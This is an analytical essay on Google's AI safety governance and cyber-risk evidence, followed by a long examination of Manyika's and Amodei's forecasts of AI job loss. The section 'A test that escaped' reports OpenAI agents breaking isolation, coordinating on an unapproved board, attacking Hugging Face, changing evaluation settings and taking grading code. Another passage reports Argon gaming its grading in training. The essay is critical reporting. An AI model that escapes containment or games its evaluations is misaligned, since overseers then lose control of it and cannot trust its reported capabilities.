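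DIGITIMES reported that some people inside Google feared the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, published by Blueprint for Free Speech, a group that supports whistleblowers, also raises a concern about access. Assessors who work alongside the people training a model hear about odd behaviour early, often in conversation. Assessors in another part of the company may see only what the developers decide to send them.

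The move came during a wider push for speed. Earlier in August, The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reported that Google was concentrating its AI leadership in Mountain View to compete better and develop Gemini faster, after delays and the loss of some talented staff. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who announced Argon's general release, had moved to California, and Hassabis had moved into what the newspaper called a strategic chairman role.

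There is a reasonable case for moving the team out of DeepMind, where assessors reported within the organisation that wanted to ship the model. Banks keep their risk officers out of the trading business for much the same reason. But a bank's risk officers do not usually report to its chief lobbyist, and the team moved to global affairs, which Kent Walker runs. If the team found that a Gemini model had crossed a critical level, that safety result would also be a political problem for global affairs. A separate reporting line to Alphabet's board would have given the team distance from DeepMind without creating that conflict.

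The fears are still predictions. The Argon report came out after the move's planned date and includes outside testing in all three misuse domains, so Google is still assessing its models and letting others examine them. It would be more useful to know whether the team can still delay a release and whether it has done so since September.

### Attacking and repairing software

Cybersecurity has the best measurements of both capability and protection, though most of them concern Google's rivals. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated company networks and lets models try to break into them. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised its hardest network without human help in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2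 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

The institute had hardened this network and had not deliberately planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. A model first beat the institute's small, weakly defended network in April. Models went from that to the hardest network in less than eight months.

The test was easier than a real attack. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards. That is the right way to find out what a model can do, but a criminal using the public version would first have to get past the model's refusals and OpenAI's monitoring. Even so, the institute considers the result consistent with OpenAI's own rating of both models' cyber capabilities as "Critical".

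It is harder to measure how well defenders are keeping up. One indication comes from Anthropic's public ledger of software flaws that its AI has found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reported a critical review of the ledger by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4 per cent of the total had a recorded fix.

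That figure probably makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Maintainers need time to write and test repairs, they have had the least time to work on the newest reports, and a ledger can omit repairs that are already finished. The flaws also existed before the AI found them, so finding them did not make the software less secure. The danger is that someone else finds the same flaw before the maintainers fix it, which becomes more likely as more people get similar models. Many maintainers are volunteers with limited time to deal with thousands of reports.

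Maintainers with enough money and staff can do much better. Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026) that Microsoft fixed more flaws that month than in any earlier full year. Microsoft credited language models for the volume.

The most reassuring figure is the share of recorded software vulnerabilities that attackers exploit, which has stayed near 1.4 per cent. By mid-November, security researchers had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. If AI had also made it easy to turn any known flaw into an attack, the exploited share should have risen.

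But because the total is much larger, a steady share still means more exploited flaws. At 1.4 per cent, attackers would have exploited about 1,400 of this year's flaws, compared with fewer than 700 of last year's. Each one needs a fix and may have harmed people. The share could also rise, because attackers have had less time to exploit the most recently discovered flaws.

These figures bear on Google's decision to recommend only level 2+ security for models that greatly help with cyberattacks. Google acknowledges that well-resourced states might want to steal such a model, but level 2+ is designed for weaker thieves. Google reasons partly that defenders could use AI too, so stronger security probably isn't worth the harm to innovation. That reasoning depends on defenders fixing flaws quickly once they are found. Microsoft's record supports this assumption, but Anthropic's ledger suggests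 that much of the world's software isn't yet fixed that quickly. Google should at least say whether it still thinks level 2+ is enough.

Google is also trying to give defenders a head start. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 1 October that Argon was going first to selected security teams through the Fairwind Program. Google says the model found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals around the world. The selected teams had nearly two weeks with Argon before its general release. That is long enough to find many flaws but, judging by Anthropic's ledger, too short for most maintainers to fix them.

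### A test that escaped

The most serious incident of the year arose from a test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was evaluating how well they could carry out cyberattacks. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity seemed aimed at finding out how the evaluation was scored, rather than at stealing the answers.

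The agents also reached OpenAI's own systems. The company said, in an account quoted by Mowshowitz, that on 19 July five agents had built on the work of others to run commands on its research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

This is good evidence that OpenAI's ability to contain its agents had fallen behind what they could do. OpenAI had isolated the agents to prevent this, and the isolation failed for more than a thousand of them at once. The company called the break-in a "warning shot". In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times (November 2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. No court has yet ruled on that allegation.

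The incident also exposes a problem for any policy that relies on tests. To find out whether a model is dangerous, a developer has to let it attempt something dangerous, often without the safeguards that would protect the public. More capable models need stronger isolation during testing, but the developer does not know how capable a model is until the test is over.

Google's framework does not clearly cover this. Its rules on safeguards cover outside releases and some internal uses, but an evaluation during training may count as "further development", which needs no such safeguards. Google has other protections. Its Argon report has a section on AI control, which means monitoring a model and preventing harmful actions even if it misbehaves. The framework also suggests isolated environments for some work. Whether these protections would work against hundreds of cooperating agents depends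 on engineering details beyond the scope of a policy document.

### How much of this applies to Google

The network tests and the Hugging Face break-in involved OpenAI's models. The estimate of faster research and the list of unfixed flaws concern Anthropic. None of this evidence measures Google's safeguards, and blaming Google for OpenAI's failure to isolate its agents would be unfair.

Evidence about OpenAI's capabilities applies to Google more readily than evidence about OpenAI's conduct. Frontier developers use similar methods and tend to catch up with one another within months, so when two OpenAI models can break into a hardened network, Google should plan for its own models to be able to do the same soon. The cyber alerts from two successive Gemini models suggest they are approaching this capability. Containment, however, depends on how carefully each company sets up its computers,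 and Google may be better or worse at this than OpenAI.

Argon sometimes tried to game its grading in training, and the OpenAI agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how they were being scored. Google reports only rare cases, and nothing like an attack on another company. But its model shares this one tendency to pursue the score instead of the task, so Google needs better isolation because of its own model's behaviour.

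Google has become more open about safety. Fortune (2025) reported that it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, apparently breaking promises to the US government and international bodies. One of them, made at a summit in Seoul, was to be publicly transparent about how it evaluated safety. Google published a long safety report on Argon in the month of its release, including an account of its own mistake.

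The evidence supports a different answer for each part of Manyika's principle. Google can measure many dangerous capabilities and does so before release. It has real safeguards, some of which have worked, but Google is mostly the one assessing their strength. Across the industry, the ability to find and exploit software flaws seems to have grown faster than the ability to repair them, and at OpenAI capability clearly outran containment in July. Nobody has shown a comparable failure at Google, but it lacks the third part, a rule that would make it stop developing a model if its safeguards fell behind.

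## Forecasts of mass job loss and Manyika's argument against them

Manyika's third claim, that AI will change far more jobs than it eliminates, is a response to others in his industry, chiefly Amodei and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI. Both had made alarming forecasts, but neither had made the prediction that Manyika later rejected.

### What Amodei and Suleyman predicted

In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), published on 28 May 2025, Amodei said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. He was referring mainly to jobs in technology, finance, law and consulting. He described one scenario in which AI cures cancer and the economy grows by 10 per cent a year, but a fifth of people have no job.

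Axios also described how the losses might happen. Companies would stop creating new positions, then stop replacing people who left, and only then start replacing existing staff with AI agents. If so, young people looking for a first job would suffer before anyone was laid off.

Amodei repeated the warning in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Fortune (2026) described as doubling down. In it he complained that some critics had overlooked his time range and thought he was claiming that AI was already displacing workers, which he agreed it probably was not. He was changing his message by May, according to *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026), but he did not withdraw the forecast. In June he wrote that large and lasting job losses were still quite likely even if everyone tried to limit the harm, and that they might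 be inherent in a technology that copies so much of human thinking (凤凰网, *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失*, 2026).

Suleyman gave the Financial Times his forecast in February 2026. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes him as expecting "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". He said that AI would fully automate most of the tasks done by lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff within 12 to 18 months. That puts the deadline between February and August 2027.

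The forecast became broader as people repeated it. *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026) reported it under a headline about "all white-collar work", and Newton put it to Manyika in much the same form. Suleyman objected in June, telling The Verge's podcast Decoder, "I said 'tasks'", according to CXM World's *Microsoft AI Boss Dials Back Prediction*. Tech.co's *AI Leaders Are No Longer Predicting A 'Jobs Apocalypse'* reports that he now expected AI to help white-collar workers with their tasks rather than replace their roles.

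Suleyman's correction was partly a retreat. He said "tasks", as the full quotation in Windows Central's *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears* shows, but he also said "fully automated", and a fully automated task no longer needs a person. If AI took over most of what accountants do, they would keep their jobs only if clients wanted much more accounting.

### Why they expect it

Suleyman's main reason is the exponential growth of computing power, which he expects to produce models that write code better than most programmers. He told the Financial Times that making a new model would become as easy as making a podcast, so any organisation could have one designed for its own work. This argument is mostly about what AI will be able to do, and it does not establish how quickly a law firm or a hospital would reorganise itself around such a model.

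Amodei deals with employment more directly in the January essay. He accepts the usual economic account of how machines affect work, using farming as his example. Early machines did part of the job and made each farmer more productive. Even when machines did 90 per cent of the work, a farmer could spend the whole day on the remaining 10 per cent and produce ten times as much. Eventually machines did nearly everything and farm employment collapsed, but people moved into factories and later into offices. Amodei thinks AI could follow the same course, but he would "bet pretty strongly against it".

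One reason is speed. In about two years, he writes, models went from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers, and people cannot change careers that fast. Another is breadth. A graduate who cannot find work in finance can normally try consulting or law, because entry-level jobs in all three require similar abilities, but those alternatives disappear if AI learns to do all three at once. Unlike past machines, AI might also be good at whatever new jobs appear.

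He also worries that AI is overtaking less able workers first and then more able ones, as it has gone from being a mediocre programmer to a very strong one. Retraining can teach a worker a new skill, but it may not help someone if AI is better than they are at every office job they could learn.

His last reason is the most relevant to Manyika's argument. New machines usually leave some tasks for people, such as loading raw material into the machine. But AI developers look for the tasks their models can't do and train the next model to do them, often within months.

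Amodei also answers common reassurances. He expects AI to speed up robotics, so manual work may be safe only for a time. He is less certain about jobs that depend on a human touch, but notes that some people already find AI more patient than a therapist. Economists may reply that, because of comparative advantage, people can always specialise in whatever they are least bad at, even if AI is better at everything. Amodei thinks this could fail in practice if AI became thousands of times more productive than people, because even the small cost of dealing with a human worker might then exceed the benefit.

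### Did anyone predict half of all jobs in two years?

No well-known forecast from two years before Manyika's interview predicted that half of all jobs would disappear within two years. The closest came from Kai-Fu Lee, who runs the investment firm Sinovation Ventures. In 2017 he said AI would "probably replace 50% of human jobs", and he later gave a deadline of about ten years (Fortune China, 2024). When an interviewer asked in March 2024 whether he still believed this, he called the prediction "uncannily accurate" (Ma, 2024, *Top VC Kai-Fu Lee says his prediction that AI will displace 50%*).

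Lee renewed his prediction, which covered half of all jobs, about two years before Manyika spoke. Its deadline is 2027, which has not yet arrived.

Other forecasts are even more dramatic, but they have later deadlines or concern something other than jobs lost. The investor Vinod Khosla told Fortune (2025) that within five years AI would be able to do 80 per cent of the work in any economically valuable job. Entrepreneur's *AI Could Cause 99% of All Workers to Be Unemployed* reports the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's prediction of near-total unemployment. In September 2026, Anthropic set out three levels of disruption to the American job market. The worst result that Jassem (2026) highlighted in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* was the loss of a fifth of white-collar jobs in four years.

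| Source of forecast | Date | What could happen | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | 2017, renewed March 2024 | AI displaces half of all jobs | 2027 |
| Amodei | May 2025 | AI eliminates half of entry-level white-collar jobs | May 2026 to May 2030 |
| Khosla | July 2025 | AI can do 80 per cent of any economically valuable job | Mid-2030 |
| Yampolskiy | 2025 | 99 per cent of workers are unemployed | 2030 |
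| Suleyman | February 2026 | AI fully automates most white-collar tasks | February to August 2027 |
| Anthropic scenario | September 2026 | A fifth of US white-collar jobs disappear | 2030 |

Amodei's forecast falls far short of the loss of half of all jobs. He estimated unemployment of 10 to 20 per cent, whereas it would exceed 50 per cent if half of all jobs disappeared and nobody who lost one found another.

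Manyika was speaking off the cuff, and "50 per cent of jobs" may have been his shorthand for Amodei's "half of all entry-level white-collar jobs". But by leaving out "entry-level white-collar", he offered to bet against a stronger claim than either Amodei or Suleyman had made, and he could win that bet even if Amodei turned out to be right.

The two men still disagree. Manyika told Platformer that job loss would not be what kept him awake at night over the next decade. Amodei's forecast period ends within the first four years of that decade.

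### Tasks and occupations

Manyika's argument starts from the difference between a task, which is one activity within a job, and an occupation, which is a type of job made up of many tasks. A radiologist reads scans but also talks to other doctors and decides what to do about an unclear result. A model that reads scans well automates one of those tasks.

McKinsey's researchers broke occupations into tasks and assessed which tasks machines could do. Their 2017 study, *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained*, estimated that technology available at the time could automate about half of all paid work activities but could fully automate fewer than 5 per cent of occupations. Newton gave the second figure as about 10 per cent when he asked whether the ratio still held, and Manyika did not correct him.

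Manyika replied that the share of tasks AI could do had risen quickly, but the share of occupations had not. He said the US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks between 850 and 1,000 occupations, and AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks in fewer than 10 per cent of them. By his account, labour economists mostly argue about whether that share will be closer to 2 or 3 per cent, or to 9 or 10, over the next decade.

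These figures don't establish stability, because they use different thresholds. In 2017 an occupation counted only if machines could do all of it, and now it counts if they can do at least 90 per cent. "Fewer than 5" and "under 10" are also both upper limits, so the true figure could have doubled or hardly moved.

The number of occupations AI could automate is also a poor guide to how many people could lose their jobs. For example, 80 out of 1,000 occupations, or 8 per cent, might employ 1 per cent of the workforce if they were small trades, or 20 per cent if they included cashiers and office clerks.

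In the study Manyika cites against forecasts of mass job loss, McKinsey estimated that automation could displace between 400 million and 800 million people worldwide by 2030, depending on how fast companies adopted it. Manyika now seldom mentions that figure. McKinsey also estimated that new demand for labour could provide enough work for those displaced, which is what Amodei mainly doubts.

### Coupled tasks

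Manyika explains the gap between tasks and occupations mainly through coupled tasks, which have to be done together, so the slowest one limits the whole. "You'll only go at the speed of the weakest link," he told Platformer.

If AI makes 90 per cent of the work in a 40-hour week 20 times faster, those 36 hours shrink to 1.8. The other 4 hours stay the same, so the week's work takes 5.8 hours, and the whole job is about 7 times faster rather than 20. Even if the AI were infinitely fast, the job could not become more than 10 times faster, because the 4 hours would remain. Computer engineers call this calculation Amdahl's law.

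The same arithmetic limits how much AI can speed up research at Google, but it is a weak answer to fears about jobs. If each person can work 7 times faster, a department of 70 people can do its old work with about 10, and the other 60 may be out of work. This could happen without anyone fully automating the occupation, which would not appear among Manyika's 10 per cent unless AI could do at least 90 per cent of its tasks.

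Much less automation could have a similar effect. If a company has 100 customer support workers and its AI can settle 60 per cent of enquiries, it needs only 40 workers, assuming the remaining enquiries take as long as before and the total number doesn't rise. Clara Shih, a former executive at Salesforce and Meta, used to share the usual hope that workers whose tasks were automated by her products would move to more interesting work. In a separate interview with Platformer, she said this had "primarily not been true" and predicted that one in five corporate roles would be especially hard hit.

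AI may also get better at the tasks that now hold up the work. If it could do 99 per cent of the job in the first example at the same speed, the week's work would take about 2.4 hours, making the worker nearly 17 times faster. Amodei expects developers to keep making such improvements, whereas Manyika thinks most jobs contain couplings that will be hard to remove. Researchers could study this in particular jobs by checking whether the tasks that AI failed at two years ago are still the ones holding up the work.

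### When lower prices create more work

Whether the company still needs the other 60 people in the department depends largely on demand. If AI makes a service cheaper, customers may buy more of it, and the company may still need everyone. Demand elasticity measures how much the quantity people buy changes when the price changes.

Suppose productivity doubles, so that each unit of output needs half as much labour, and the price also halves. With a constant price elasticity of demand of 1.5, people buy 2^1.5, or about 2.83, times as much. Producing that with half the labour per unit takes about 1.41 times as many workers, so employment rises by about 41 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.5, people buy only about 1.41 times as much, and employment falls by about 29 per cent. With an elasticity of 1, employment stays the same. In general, if productivity rises by a factor of A and prices fall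 by the same factor, employment changes by a factor of A^(e − 1), where e is the elasticity.

Manyika thinks demand for software is elastic. People want far more of it than programmers have had time to write, so cheaper programming should lead to many more programs. Newton had heard something similar from the heads of two technology companies, Box and Palo Alto Networks, who both said they could not hire enough engineers. They know this market well, but their experience may not apply to other kinds of office work.

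Manyika accepts that demand for some activities is limited. Payroll is a plausible example, since a company that pays its 500 employees once a month will not start paying them twice a month because the software got cheaper. Food is the classic case, since people can eat only so much. Amodei notes that about 90 per cent of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, while farming now employs a low single-digit percentage.

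The calculation also assumes that the company passes the whole saving on to customers. If labour is half of a product's cost and the other costs stay the same, doubling the workers' productivity lowers the price by 25 per cent at most. At an elasticity of 1.5, people then buy about 54 per cent more, and the company needs 23 per cent fewer workers. Elasticity would have to be about 2.4 to keep employment unchanged. If the company kept the saving as profit instead of cutting its price, it would need half as many workers whatever the elasticity.

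Rising demand therefore protects jobs only if it grows at least as fast as productivity, and larger productivity gains are harder to match. If demand for the work of the department of 70 had an elasticity of 0.5, and the department passed on its whole sevenfold gain in lower prices, employment there would fall by about 62 per cent. Manyika's argument works for software if demand is as elastic as he thinks. To extend it to the rest of white-collar work, he would need estimates of elasticity by occupation, which he has not offered.

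Even where jobs survive, they may pay less. While at McKinsey, Manyika discussed a study of 23 developed countries in the Future of Life Institute's *James Manyika on Global Economic and Technological Trends*. Most of the countries had gained jobs this century, but many of the new jobs paid poorly and workers' incomes had become less secure. He now sorts jobs into lost, gained and changed, which leaves out pay and income security. A bookkeeper who becomes a delivery driver counts as one job lost and one gained, even if their pay falls by a third.

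### Slow adoption and new kinds of work

Manyika's most convincing point is that companies and cities adopt inventions unevenly. He told Platformer that San Francisco, where he lives, has had driverless cars for three years, but that someone in Chicago would have no idea what he was talking about. He expects AI to spread faster than the machines of the Industrial Revolution but more slowly than progress in the laboratory suggests.

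This counts heavily against Suleyman's original forecast, which allowed at most 18 months for both the invention and its adoption. Angelo cites a 2025 Thomson Reuters report in which lawyers, accountants and auditors were still trying AI on narrow tasks such as reviewing documents. Sam Altman of OpenAI admitted in May 2026 that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then.

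Amodei has already allowed for slow adoption. He expects AI to be capable of most jobs in much less than five years, but gives a range of one to five years for entry-level job losses because some companies will be slow to adopt it. He also thinks start-ups will help older companies adopt AI or take their customers. If he is right, a cautious company protects its employees only until a competitor with very few employees undercuts it. Slow adoption is therefore a reason to expect the losses nearer 2030 than 2026, but it does not show that they will not happen.

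Manyika also points to new occupations. Citing the economist David Autor and others, he says more than 60 per cent of the jobs in today's economy did not exist in 1945, and that technology created many of them. That change took about 80 years, so at an even pace the share of new jobs would have grown by less than one percentage point a year. Amodei is worried about the next few years, and someone who loses a job at 24 cannot wait several decades for a new industry to appear. New work may arrive faster this time, since AI also makes it easier to start a company, but it would have to be work that AI could not also learn to do.

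### How long a task AI can finish

One fact Manyika cited weakens his argument against forecasts of mass job loss. He said that in 2017 machines could reliably complete automated tasks lasting 30 seconds or a minute, and that by May 2026 some of those tasks lasted "four-plus hours".

Going from one minute to four hours in about nine years is a 240-fold increase, or one doubling about every 14 months. If this pace had continued, AI would have reached eight-hour tasks, a full working day, in the summer of 2027. But by December 2026 the best models already often finished programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic also suggests that a figure from May will soon be out of date.

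Any such figure depends on how often the AI has to succeed. A model that completed each hour of work correctly 95 per cent of the time, with no chance to fix its mistakes, would complete 81 per cent of four-hour tasks and 66 per cent of eight-hour tasks. That might be good enough for a first draft that someone will check, but not for filing a company's tax return. Programming also suits AI unusually well because a computer can test whether the code works, which is rarely possible with a legal contract.

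Task length matters because a long task is usually a group of coupled tasks. An engineer who spends four hours fixing a bug has to find the cause, choose a fix, write it, test it and perhaps start again. An AI needs a person to connect these steps unless it can do the whole sequence itself. Manyika treats longer tasks and coupled tasks as separate points, but his argument from coupled tasks gets weaker as AI gets better at longer ones.

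Manyika could reply that the hardest couplings are between people, such as winning a client's trust or getting two departments to agree. That is probably true of senior jobs. Entry-level staff spend more of their time on self-contained work that someone else assigns and checks, which is the kind AI does best. Manyika's argument is therefore weakest for the jobs Amodei singled out. When Newton asked him about people graduating in June, Manyika called the future "actually pretty exciting" and talked about the skills they would need, but he did not say how many would find jobs.

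### Help for displaced workers

Manyika's proposals draw largely on the "China shock", the surge of Chinese imports in the early 2000s that closed many American factories. He estimates that it affected about 4 million jobs, not very many for an economy as large as the United States'. But for people in the affected towns and occupations, "it was everything". He thinks the government did nowhere near enough for them, and wants it to do better this time through training, wage insurance and support for people changing jobs.

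Wage insurance temporarily pays a worker part of the difference between an old wage and a lower new one. For example, someone who lost a $60,000 job and took another at $40,000 might receive half the gap, or $10,000 a year, for two years. Unlike unemployment benefit, it rewards people for taking a new job quickly, even if the pay is worse, but it doesn't help those who cannot find one.

Manyika told the Future of Life Institute that American tax rules favour machines over people. Companies can write off equipment and get tax incentives for research, but they have nothing comparable for teaching their staff new skills. He wanted similar incentives for training, on a similar scale. This would correct a real bias, since a company keeps the equipment it buys but may lose the workers it trains to a competitor.

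Knowing what to train people for is harder. Manyika used to tell parents of 18-year-olds that their children should learn to code. He now says the advice was right at the time but may no longer be, because AI can write the code, and he recommends a broader education in computer science. A local training office will also struggle to choose skills that will last a decade if someone with Manyika's background could not be sure which would. Short courses for jobs that employers are trying to fill now are probably a safer use of public money than long ones based on a forecast.

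The trade shock may also be a poor guide to where help is needed. It hit factory towns that often had few other employers. AI is more likely to hit office workers in large cities, who normally have more employers to apply to. But if Amodei is right about how broadly AI will affect work, those employers will be cutting the same kinds of jobs at the same time.

Amodei supports many of the same policies. 凤凰网 reports that his June essay backed wage insurance, training subsidies, better job matching, tax breaks for companies that keep their staff, and better government data on AI's effects. If AI permanently reduced the demand for human labour, he would also support a universal basic income, paid for by taxes on AI companies and capital gains, and accounts that gave everyone a share in the wealth AI creates. A year earlier, he suggested to Axios that the government could take perhaps 3 per cent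 of the revenue AI companies earn when people use their models.

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) groups policies for workers into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. Wage insurance is a buffer. Manyika has not suggested any brake on automation. He told the Future of Life Institute that ageing countries can no longer rely on a growing workforce and will need technology to make them richer, so he would rather help the people it displaces than slow it down.

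That is a reasonable choice if displaced workers can find other jobs. Wage insurance and training both depend on those jobs existing, so Manyika's policies would work best if his forecast is right and would fail many people if Amodei's is. Since both men support wage insurance and training, Congress could start with those. It could also decide in advance how high unemployment must be, and for how long, before broader income support begins, so workers would not have to wait for politicians to agree on whose forecast was right.

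## What employment data show so far

By late 2026 there had been no mass job loss in the United States, but people in their early twenties were finding it harder to get hired for the kinds of office work AI does well. Manyika can cite the overall numbers and Amodei those for young people. Much of their disagreement now depends on how much AI has caused young people's difficulties.

### Young workers in AI-exposed jobs

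The best-known evidence comes from three Stanford University economists. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, whose title likens young workers to the birds that once warned miners of gas, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly pay records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They released the paper in August 2025 and revised it that November. A year after the first version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended it with data through June 2026, covering 3.5 million to 5 million full-time employees a month.

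An occupation is AI-exposed if current AI can do or assist with a large share of its tasks. The economists sorted occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed, using ratings that other researchers had produced with the help of GPT-4. They then counted the employees of each age in each group, using the same set of companies throughout so that firms joining or leaving ADP would not distort the trend.

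Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, there would have been 110 young people in them by June for every 100 at the start. There were 89, which is 19 per cent fewer. This shortfall is the paper's headline figure, and it does not mean that 19 per cent of these young people lost their jobs. In July 2025, the shortfall was 15 per cent.

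The gap opened mainly because companies hired fewer young people. Departures do not explain it, because young people in highly exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them, and this drop was no smaller than the one among young people in the least exposed jobs. Amodei had expected the losses to begin this way.

Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent, and even the most exposed group grew by about 4 per cent. Employees aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 per cent of them started in the two most exposed groups. A shortfall of 21 jobs per 100 in that part of the workforce is at most 1.2 per cent of all jobs in the sample, which is why a serious problem for new graduates barely affects the national totals.

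Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of conversations with its Claude models to study how people use AI in each occupation. Some users hand a task over to Claude, while others work on it with Claude's help. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell most in occupations where users tended to hand tasks over. An occupation one standard deviation higher on this measure had roughly 10 percentage points less employment growth for that age group. They found no such decline in occupations where people mostly worked alongside the model, and workers over 40 did slightly better there. This is some of their best evidence that AI is involved, because an ordinary hiring slump would be unlikely to follow how people use a chatbot.

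Base pay differs little between jobs that are more and less exposed to AI, for young workers or anyone else. But the data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations such as software.

### Did the decline start before ChatGPT?

Manyika objected to this research when he spoke to Platformer in May 2026. He recalled that the sharp declines in the paper "happened around October 2022", a month before ChatGPT came out. He therefore thought interest rates and the after-effects of the pandemic explained most of the declines, with perhaps "a tiny sliver that's AI-driven".

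October 2022 is prominent in the November 2025 version of the paper because Brynjolfsson and colleagues chose it as their baseline. They set employment in every group to 1 in that month and measured later changes from there. The lines on such a chart all meet in October 2022, whatever was happening to jobs at the time, and spread out on either side. In the latest version, the authors moved the baseline to November 2022, so the lines now meet a month later.

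Manyika still has a point about the timing. The authors wrote that the pattern was clearest from late 2022 and early 2023, and employment of young software developers peaked in late 2022. Few companies could have reorganised their staff around ChatGPT within weeks of its release.

*Looking for the Ladder*, by the Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet, makes this argument in more detail. Nearly half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. Companies could not build ChatGPT into their own software until March of that year, and OpenAI did not sell a version with security guarantees for businesses until August. Advertised vacancies in the most exposed occupations had peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT was released. Iscenko and Curto Millet thank Manyika and Kent Walker for their comments,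 so Manyika's version in May probably owes something to theirs and should not count as a second, independent opinion.

In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compared exposed and less exposed young workers within the same company, which controls for anything that affects a company's whole workforce, such as a bad year for sales. Measured this way, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024. They conceded that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier fall.

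That concession helps Manyika less than it seems to. A decline that begins in 2024 fits AI better than one that begins in 2022, because by then companies had had time to buy and try the tools. But the within-company estimates have proved fragile. When the authors improved how they matched job titles to occupations for the August revision, these estimates changed more than the simple comparison did, and the authors no longer use them for their headline figure.

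A longer run of data makes October 2022 look even less like a turning point. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared young people's employment in the most and least exposed occupations at companies with records going back to 2018. Exposed jobs did much better early in the pandemic, when office staff could work from home and restaurants had to close. Employment in the most exposed jobs relative to the least exposed peaked in mid-2020, about 13 percentage points above its pre-pandemic level. This relative employment was back to its pre-pandemic level by November 2022 and has since fallen about another 17 points.

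The relative decline began more than two years before ChatGPT and averaged about 0.4 points a month both before and after its release in November 2022. The earlier part was fairly clearly due to restaurants and shops rehiring as the pandemic eased. But a simple recovery should have stopped once exposed jobs were back in their old position, and the decline continued for another three and a half years. Manyika is right that AI did not start the decline, but we cannot infer from the starting date how much AI has contributed since.

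### Interest rates, remote work and education

The main rival explanation is that borrowing became expensive. The US Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and summer 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Unemployment among Americans aged 20 to 24 rose from 5.5 per cent in spring 2023 to 8.2 per cent in December 2025.

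Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that high interest rates hit AI-exposed jobs especially hard. About 38 per cent of workers in the most exposed occupations are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2 per cent in the least exposed. The authors regard these industries as the most sensitive to the cost of capital.

They also explain why a general hiring freeze would look like a problem specific to young workers. Suppose an occupation employs equal numbers of people at every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year. The 22-year-olds turn 23 and nobody replaces them, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter even though nobody has lost a job. Older groups stay about the same size because younger colleagues age into them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that do not require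 a degree, where this effect should differ less between exposed and unexposed work.

To account for interest rates, they used estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to rate changes. The occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tended to be the least exposed to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity barely changed the gap between the most and least exposed young workers, which stayed at about 18 percentage points. The estimates predate 2020 and mostly reflect goods-producing industries, so they may understate how much the 2022 rate increases hurt office work.

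The gap's continued growth is better evidence that interest rates are not the whole explanation. Rates stopped rising in 2023 and later fell, yet the gap grew from 15 to 19 per cent in the most recent year of data. Excess hiring by technology companies during the pandemic does not explain the gap either, because excluding computer occupations hardly changes it and excluding technology firms shrinks it only slightly.

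Remote work is harder to rule out. A company may be reluctant to hire beginners if nobody is in the office to train them, and AI can help with many of the jobs that people can do from home. In the ADP data, adjusting for remote work reduces the gap only from about 18 to 15 points. But two other researchers, Lambert and Schindler, used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that the same adjustment considerably weakened the link with AI.

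Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes the most difference, halving the gap to about 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8 points, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. If students who missed classes during the pandemic left university less prepared, employers might be avoiding recent graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI is especially good at what universities teach, such as law, mathematics and data analysis, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect. The authors treat the two results as the ends of a plausible range.

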